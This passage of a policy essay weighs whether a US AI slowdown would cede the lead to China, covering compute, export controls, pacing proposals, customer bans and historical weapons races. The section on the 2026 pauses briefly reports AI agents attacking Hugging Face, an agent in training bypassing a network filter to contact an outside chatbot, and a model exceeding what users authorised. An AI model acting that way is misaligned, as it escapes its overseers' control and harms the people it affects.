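An American lab would have much less room to slow down if China pooled its compute. *Why America Wins*, an earlier essay from the AI Futures Project, assumes that China gathers 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project while the leading American company has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. The American company could then give up between a third and a half of its compute before the Chinese project matched it, compared with 71% under Parrack's ratio. China would have to pool almost all its compute to reach 10%. The essay predicted that pooling would begin in 2026, but late that year Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still training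 separate models.

On the logarithmic formula, a failure of export controls would shorten the American lead by more than twice as much as halving American compute would. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, cites Institute for Progress projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much. By the formula, that drop from 10 times to two would shorten the lead by about seven and a half months. Alexander finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips.

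The controls tightened on 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule took effect that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s, a small cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Under the formula, losing that third would extend the American lead by about two months, well short of the six in the title. The gain is therefore uncertain even if the government enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts it will do.

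The first effects seem to be large for some companies. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the defences against distillation to hurt sooner than the compute limits, because they affect the refinement of existing models, while the compute limits affect the large training runs behind new flagships. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* mentions two ways round the rule: middlemen who could rent data centres in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Nvidia H200 chips said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong.

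If the rule holds, Chinese labs would be least able to exploit a slowdown in 2027. A slowdown would be riskier in the 2030s, when both Alexander and the AI Futures Project think China may be making enough of its own chips.

The United States could plausibly lose its lead by accident, because measurements of the lead range from four months to nine, and a government that planned on nine could slow down for too long. Parrack's argument about compute is somewhat reassuring. A lab that had fallen a month behind could put its chips back into research and, at 1.9 times its rival's speed, catch up in little more than a month. Even at parity, he writes, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. Alexander is less confident about deployment. He expects China to do best at applying AI in factories, drones and robots, and having more chips isn't enough to get models used there.

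### Proposals for pacing

How much of the lead a slowdown uses up depends on its design, and the proposals of 2026 vary a good deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, describe four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones;
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (for example 70%) and for safety research that the company publishes (for example 25%);
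- a cap on the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research, for instance by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a limit on the risk a company may create, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to enforce it.

They would start with the simplest measures and choose either the compute shares or the cap on research models. They value domestic pacing partly because it would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

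Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the compute option in more detail. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would then limit research that makes models more capable to 15% of their compute, down from 64% in the paper's example. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by about a year.

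Cutting the share of compute from 64% to 15% undoes about two doublings. By the formula, this causes a delay of 6.8 months, slightly more than the present lead. Larsen and Dean's own estimate gives a similar result. If American labs arrive a year late and Chinese labs, 6.5 months behind, don't slow down, China gets there first by more than five months. If Chinese labs slip by half as much as American ones, the United States is still ahead by about two weeks. Lifland and colleagues' example leaves 5% of compute for everything else, and a cut from 64% to 5% would cause a delay of about 12 months. These calculations assume that Chinese labs don't cut their own research and that 64% is typical.

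Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough. They would use it to set up something more durable, such as international agreements.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts the options for a slowdown into input limits, safety gates that a company must pass before it develops further, and speed limits on progress itself. He would combine them in sequence. He thinks companies could game input limits fairly easily, a problem that Larsen and Dean's logs and audits are meant to solve. Evasion would preserve more of the lead, but only because the slowdown would provide less extra time.

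Leicht also thinks that "but China" is no longer enough to stop Congress or the administration from acting alone, because the lead is large and AI progress has become so volatile. Trump and Bessent's statements that September suggest otherwise. He worries that frightened politicians will do something crude, such as shutting a lab, if nobody has prepared a better method. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would still prepare for it, and extend the lead over China to gain time.

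### Alexander and Krishnan on the cost of safety rules

Most safety legislation requires much less than this. Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

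An American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large. Under the logarithmic formula, that would shorten the lead by three days. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. If ten rules each added 10% to the cost of a training run, they would double it. That would have the same effect as halving compute and would shorten the lead by 3.25 months.

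He isn't even sure the rules would slow the United States relative to China. Requiring labs to protect their models keeps out Chinese spies, and requiring chips to report their location makes them harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules.

Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that the direct cost of compliance is a poor guide to how much compliance slows a company down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it strains the business far more than that share suggests. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001. He doubts that China will remain content to follow, since its government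 can redirect money very quickly once it sees a strategic opportunity.

Krishnan doesn't measure the friction, but his objection matters more than it first appears to, because friction slows all the work, while Alexander's 1–2% is a cost per training run. If rules slowed American research by 2%, the country would lose about a week each year. At 20%, it would lose 2.4 months each year, and a 6.5-month lead would be gone in under three years unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Neither essay shows that bills like SB 53 would slow research by anything close to 20%.

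### If AI systems speed up research

Krishnan thinks the answer also depends on how fast AI progress becomes. A slightly slower American industry is tolerable if progress stays gradual, but every month matters if AI systems start improving themselves and the race is close. All the calculations above assume roughly today's rate of progress.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project imagines AI systems that multiply the number of top researchers a thousandfold. Progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the researchers have to share chips for their experiments. At that speed, a month brings about as much progress as two years do now. A short slowdown just before then could leave American labs far behind if it let a Chinese lab reach that speed first.

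The shortage of chips also favours the Americans. Once AI systems do the research, the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its compute, and human talent hardly matters. The AI Futures Project thinks that even two to four times as much human talent would then do little for China.

These two effects work in opposite directions, and which one is larger depends partly on how much each month of progress speeds up research. In an invented example, an American lab's extra chips make its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab's when their models are equally good. If each month of progress speeds up research by 10%, the Chinese lab would have to be almost seven months ahead before its better models made up for having fewer chips. If the figure is 30%, two and a half months would be enough. Nobody knows the real figure, and Fist and colleagues think it is unclear how much automated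 research will accelerate progress.

Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule for research models would weaken this feedback in American labs. But if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese models are nine months behind the best unreleased American ones, American labs would be doing research with models about as good as China's newest. Their remaining advantage in research would be their chips.

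## Cases in which one side withdrew or held back

No frontier lab has yet closed for the sake of safety, so the argument has not been tested directly. In the nearest cases, which are smaller, American companies have turned away Chinese customers, the US government has forced a new model off the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paused parts of their research. Governments have also built weapons because they feared a rival, and in one case given them up. None of these cases is a clean test, because other things changed at the same time.

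### Turning away Chinese customers

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China that from 9 July it would block their access to its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. No government had ordered it to do so. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* explains that China already blocked ChatGPT and that developers had been using the API to get around the block.

Chinese companies immediately tried to win over OpenAI's customers. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, Baidu and Zhipu (now better known as Z.ai) each offered them 50 million free tokens, and Alibaba offered 22 million. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba offered to move OpenAI's users over at a discount. Moonshot had made its API compatible with OpenAI's, so customers could switch by changing a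 few settings.

This looks like an example of the national slot, but the customers had other choices. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, let customers in Hong Kong keep using them and published a guide for the rest of China on moving to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner. Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* predicted little effect, because AI services in China already needed official approval and many Chinese companies that relied on GPT ran it on overseas sites. The state newspaper Global Times cited unnamed insiders who also expected most companies to be little affected. These accounts describe offers and expectations, and none gives the number of customers who moved.

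OpenAI gave up customers in China, but it didn't slow its research. It introduced o1 in September 2024, and Chinese labs then had to catch up.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to Chinese-controlled firms wherever they operate, as announced in its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule covers any firm more than 50% Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times that Anthropic wanted to limit Beijing's use of its technology for military and intelligence purposes, and that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

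Nobody has published figures on where those customers went, but they didn't have to choose a Chinese model. Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate that no other frontier company had such an ownership rule (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). If so, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could have switched to OpenAI or Google as easily as to Alibaba. Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs evaded the ban by using disguised accounts to keep collecting Claude's answers.

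The loss of a few hundred million dollars was small for Anthropic, about 1% or less of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the following May. A ban on that scale can't show what would happen if Anthropic gave up all of its customers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected far more people, though Anthropic didn't choose it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic believed the government did this because of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company disputed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but complied by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for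 everyone. Its other models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Its shares closed up by a third the following Monday, according to AI Central's newsletter *Investor and Informant*. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who thought the rally showed that investors had immediately understood the opportunity. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the suspension affected, at most, when the company launched it and how it advertised it.

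The best evidence on whether American customers left comes from Ramp, a business payments company that tracks which AI suppliers its American customers pay. The table combines figures from Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI thesis*, and from Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The May figures, and SpaceXAI's for June, are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reports.

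| Share of American businesses paying | May 2026 | June | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| SpaceXAI | not given | 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Platforms that host many models (share of businesses that buy AI) | not given | 5.8% | 6.1% | not given |

The bottom row is Ramp's rough proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. It had been rising since January, when it was 4.5%. Anthropic gained customers in the month it lost its best model, and 93% of the businesses that used the hosting platforms in June also paid Anthropic. Firms buying AI for the first time still chose American suppliers in July.

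These figures could miss a lot of switching, because Ramp counts a business as a customer however little it spends. A company that kept its Claude subscription but moved half its work to DeepSeek would look the same in the table. Ramp also covers only American businesses, and foreign ones had more reason to worry that the US government might cut them off again. Few businesses seem to have wanted Fable 5 in the first place. A month after its return, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to its price, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

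Data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from many companies, look much better for China. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, Chinese models had handled more than 30% of its traffic every week since 8 February, and as much as 46% in some weeks, against an average of 11% the year before. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), puts the Chinese share of American companies' use of OpenRouter at about 58% in mid-July, after a brief spike to 63% in the first week of the month.

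AI Central's *The Undercut* attributes part of this growth to the suspension, and claims that American firms used Chinese models much more while Fable 5 was unavailable. The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because the rise began four or five months before the suspension and the spike came in the week when Fable 5 returned. The suspension could still have contributed, since some firms may have taken a few weeks to switch and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available to only about 20 organisations until 9 July. But price is enough to explain most of the trend. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models were 60–90% cheaper. Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, gave savings of millions of dollars as a reason.

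### What market share is worth at the frontier

A company can lose market share while staying at the technical frontier. OpenRouter's figures measure market share in tokens, and cheap tokens bring in little revenue. If Chinese models handled 46% of the traffic and American models the rest, Chinese models would earn about 15% of the revenue if their prices were 80% lower. Their share would be about 25% if their prices were 60% lower, and 8% if they were 90% lower.

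Some of that revenue would not reach a Chinese lab. Most of the popular Chinese models are open-weight, so an American hosting company can download one, run it on its own chips and keep the fee. 80,000 Hours points out that open models are hard to make money from, and reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The American companies' revenue grew quickly over the same summer. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes figures the Financial Times obtained from people familiar with the companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's passed $40 billion. If the six Chinese companies' share was still a tenth at that point, they were earning about $10 billion a year between them, less than Anthropic added in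 two months.

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would cost American labs revenue but that the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. The events of that summer suggest that customers have other options. When Fable 5 disappeared, they could use an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's. When the government held up the general release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days, customers could wait, and many probably did. The Financial Times credited the launch with lifting OpenAI's annualised revenue by 35% in the quarter to date. If the best models became scarce, some customers would presumably use less AI.

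DoorDash, the American food delivery company, gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest tasks, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms*. For such a customer, a Chinese model can replace an ordinary American model but not the best one. If Anthropic withdrew, DoorDash would need another model for the hardest tasks, and the next best ones were American.

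Chhabra's testimony draws a similar distinction, treating the frontier, the spread of a country's AI abroad and its adoption at home as separate contests. He thinks the United States could lead at the frontier and still lose a lasting strategic advantage. Someone who fears that outcome should worry about OpenRouter's figures even if Chinese models never catch up. But that worry is a reason to want cheaper American models and wider adoption, neither of which requires a safety-focused lab to push the frontier forward.

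Market share could affect the frontier in the longer run, because American labs need revenue to pay for research. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. These heavy users are the kind of customers most likely to try other models. In June the median business on the hosting platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. If a few hundred of these heavy users moved most of their work elsewhere, American labs would lose significant revenue long before Ramp's count of customers changed much. But China would benefit at the frontier only if Chinese labs, which are short of both money and chips, received that revenue and found chips to spend it on.

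### The pauses of August and September 2026

The pauses of 2026 come closer to the restraint the argument describes, because they affected research as well as sales. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, which it announced on 18 August. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

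OpenAI paused again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI suspended other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

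OpenAI's position hardly suffered from the August pause. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run, and the model took first place on Epoch AI's index. After the September pause, the companies that moved ahead were also American. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In late November Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's ranking, as Tom's Hardware reported, and the best Chinese model was still behind models from four American companies.

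Chinese developers were having trouble with their own releases by then. VOA reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source told Reuters it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates, according to *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

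If any lab took OpenAI's place, it was Anthropic. This is what the company slot predicts, and it suggests a high *r*. It provides almost no evidence about *k*, however, because Washington's rule on rented chips and stronger American defences against distillation were hindering Chinese labs that autumn. If China failed to exploit OpenAI's pauses, those measures may be the reason.

A pause of a few weeks provides very little evidence. Two weeks of progress amount to about half a point on Epoch AI's index, far less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. Labs also have finished models waiting for release, so a training pause in August might not affect what customers can buy until months later, and a Chinese response would take even longer. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so few customers had a reason to switch. SpaceXAI had the largest gain in Ramp's October figures, but OpenAI's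 share held steady.

A longer delay affected China's whole AI industry in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. He thinks this really slowed the companies down. American firms didn't take over the Chinese market, partly because China blocked their chatbots. Chinese models have since stayed about seven months behind American ones on average.

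The episode is mild evidence that a country can delay its releases for months and remain a serious competitor. It doesn't show what would happen if the United States did the same, because China was already behind and could use the wait to learn from newer American models.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of a race against a rival that wasn't really racing. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists urged the American government to take up nuclear research because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had scientists working on nuclear research, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial programme to make a bomb. They never had anything comparable to the American project, which employed well over 100,000 people. Late in 1944 American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg that made this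 clear, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, tells both this story and that of Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear strategist, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked day and night at RAND because he believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 he learned that it had four, while the United States had about 40. Belfield argues that intelligent people with good motives convinced themselves that they were in a race, helped to build extremely dangerous weapons, and found out too late that their rival was well behind. He warns people who work on AI against the same mistake.

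If the United States had held back in 1942, Germany wouldn't have taken its place, so this case points to a *k* of about zero. But a mistake as large as Szilard's is unlikely with AI, because he had almost no information about the German programme, whereas anyone can download the leading Chinese models and test them. It is much easier to misjudge what Chinese developers are aiming for, or how fast they would go if American labs slowed down. Rotblat's example is also relevant to a lab that says it builds only because of China, since his colleagues stayed after their original reason had gone.

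The Soviet bomb suggests a negative *k*. The first one, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies had passed to Moscow. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. American progress therefore brought the Soviet bomb forward by perhaps two or three years. If the Americans had moved more slowly, the spies would have had less to steal, and Stalin, who made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, would probably have felt less urgency.

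In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. If an AI lab suddenly stopped publishing or releasing models, observers might similarly guess that its work had become secret, whether or not it had stopped its research.

AI differs from the bomb in what a thief gets. Even with Fuchs's information, Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors, which took years. Someone who steals a finished model's parameters can run the model immediately, given enough chips. But a bomb design stays useful for decades, while a stolen model is out of date within a year or so, so the thief has to keep stealing. That continuing dependence would make *k* more negative than it was for the bomb.

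Biological weapons are the strongest historical case for people who distrust one-sided restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited further work to defence. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections, and then greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

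Part of the reason was that Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, recalls this disbelief in *Biohazard* (1999). Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged it by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Soviet scientists also told their leaders that genetic engineering, which arrived in the early 1970s, would make new weapons possible.

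*k* appears positive here, since one side stopped and the other did more. But insofar as Soviet officials were responding to an American programme that they wrongly thought still existed, their expansion wasn't a response to restraint, and a real programme might have provoked just as much. The case does show that a rival may not slow down if it can't see that the other side has. Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on the rival being able to see this.

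The United States gave up little when Nixon ended its biological weapons programme, because it had nuclear weapons and its military saw little value in biological ones. American labs have no such substitute for frontier AI and would lose most of their business if they gave it up. A slowdown would be easier to notice than the end of a weapons programme, since customers would see that new models had stopped arriving. But without inspections, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the labs had stopped work or were still building models without releasing them, as they already do for months at a time.

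## What Chinese labs and officials say and do about the frontier

The argument doesn't depend on China racing. If every American lab stopped and Chinese labs carried on at their usual pace, a Chinese model would probably become the best in the world within a year or so. Chinese aims matter more for *k*, because they affect whether Chinese labs would speed up when American ones slowed down. Ambition alone doesn't make a speed-up likely. A government that badly wants first place may already be pushing its labs as fast as their chips allow, while a less interested one might have room to push harder and do so once the lead came within reach.

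### Plans for putting AI to use

American worry about a Chinese bid for the frontier goes back to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then Chinese policy has concentrated on getting AI into use. The AI+ initiative, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint for the national strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

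AGI does appear in other documents. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to its development, and the government promised in its March 2026 Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That promise is vaguer than the AI+ target. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", so officials who use it may mean a widely useful technology rather than the human-level system that American labs are trying to build.

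Beijing's conduct fits these plans fairly well. Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Beijing also told AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips, an odd choice for a government that thought the next few months would settle who dominates. Washington had just approved those sales, so by the same test it wasn't racing either. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, given its willingness to loosen chip controls.

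### Founders with larger ambitions

Some heads of Chinese AI companies want more than adoption. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, as Rohit Krishnan points out in Strange Loop Canon. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot to build AGI, and one of his milestones is a system that keeps improving itself without human input. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba alongside Meta among the established companies trying to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point.

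Chinese labs have much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Transformer reports that Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba spends far more than Z.ai. In February 2025 it announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. But according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX alone about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which comes to about $15 billion a year.

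Low spending could mean that Chinese companies don't take AGI very seriously, or that they can't buy the chips. Liang has called access to chips his biggest barrier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, the national emphasis on adoption is partly a response to scarcity and could change if chips became plentiful.

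Founders also have reasons to exaggerate, since a grand mission attracts engineers and investors in China as in California. Chinese scientists hold more varied views. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI will have to interact with the physical world.

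### Release rules and safety promises

China has had binding rules on chatbots since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering it to the Chinese public. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. This was part of the industry-wide delay that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described. Beijing evidently didn't value speed above everything else, since it held back China's best-known rival to ChatGPT while American companies were pulling ahead.

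The rules have less effect on the frontier because they cover services offered to the public in China, and a company can train a more powerful model for its own use without approval. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The Chinese system therefore delays releases more than it limits research.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He thinks the idea depends on three false promises: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, speeds up innovation, and makes the country safer. He disputes the lasting lead by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But percentages are a poor measure of the gap, and the lag in months has been much more persistent. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce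 uncertainty and attract investment. Baidu's experience with Ernie Bot only partly supports this. The approval process delayed Baidu by nearly half a year, but Chinese labs as a group did not fall steadily further behind afterwards.

Chinese companies and officials have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious dangers and set up safety teams. Two months later, government-backed researchers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, at an event during the Paris AI summit. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, attended a closed-door meeting there and thinks the association's members do advanced work on testing models. But he notes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion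 of Control* that no leading Chinese AI company attended a large safety meeting in Singapore that spring. DeepSeek's promise has had limited visible effect. One of its later models complied with 94% of malicious requests in the American government's test.

### A race between American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, is the best-known critic of the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to justify doing so. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's methods as a promising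 step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

According to Transformer, whose article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Warnings about Chinese competition have been useful to people in the industry, which is a reason to check them but doesn't make them false.

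Epoch AI's index is better evidence. First place has passed repeatedly between American companies, and no Chinese lab has held it. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of who is competing for first place, but Chinese labs might have the same record if they were trying their hardest and lacked chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss the value of leading, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI might at some point let the leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely.

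Triolo puts more of the blame on American policy. He argues that Washington turned commercial competition into a contest between states by trying to cut China off from advanced chips. He describes the companies that build China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. American officials dispute this, and one told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

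In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, written for Lawfare, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military AI has no finish line, because rivals soon copy each advance. They say a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation, and that politicians who talk of winning should say so if that is what they mean. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, while AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. They respond to the fear of self-improving AI by arguing that returns usually diminish, so a rival that started improving its own systems a little later would soon catch up. If they are wrong about diminishing returns, a short lead could matter a great deal.

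Their argument is about what first place is worth, and they say little about what Beijing wants. Governments can compete for a prize that doesn't exist, just as Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues worked to close a nonexistent missile gap.

### If Beijing changed its mind

Krishnan thinks Chinese disbelief in AGI is an "unstable parameter" on which to base American policy. He points out that Chinese officials don't always reveal their priorities, and that the Communist Party has an extraordinary record of moving capital into industries it considers strategic. China now leads in several industries, including electric cars, solar panels and 5G equipment. He also doubts that an American breakthrough would stay secret for long, so Chinese leaders could learn quite early that they had been wrong about AGI.

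Triolo describes how a Chinese mobilisation might begin. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's compute. If it decided that the race had come down to one or two companies, it could direct chips to them. That would be much quicker than building chip factories and would give one lab more compute without adding to the country's total. More money alone would help less, because chips are the main shortage.

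An American success is probably the event most likely to persuade Beijing. The State Council published its 2017 AI plan two months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the world's top-ranked Go player. DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared. If Chinese disbelief is as fragile as Krishnan thinks, pushing ahead could end it sooner than slowing down would. A defender of the lab could answer that Beijing will be persuaded eventually, and that the United States should have the longest possible lead when that happens. This argument supports protecting the national lead, for instance with chip controls, but it doesn't show that the lead depends on one company.

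Published plans are decent evidence of China's current priorities, because the government uses them to set targets and funding for officials down to the local level. They are much weaker evidence of what the government will want in five years, and they can't rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work after signing a treaty against it. Chinese leaders have also never had to decide how to respond to a real American slowdown, so even a sincere account of their aims today might not predict their decision.

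### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

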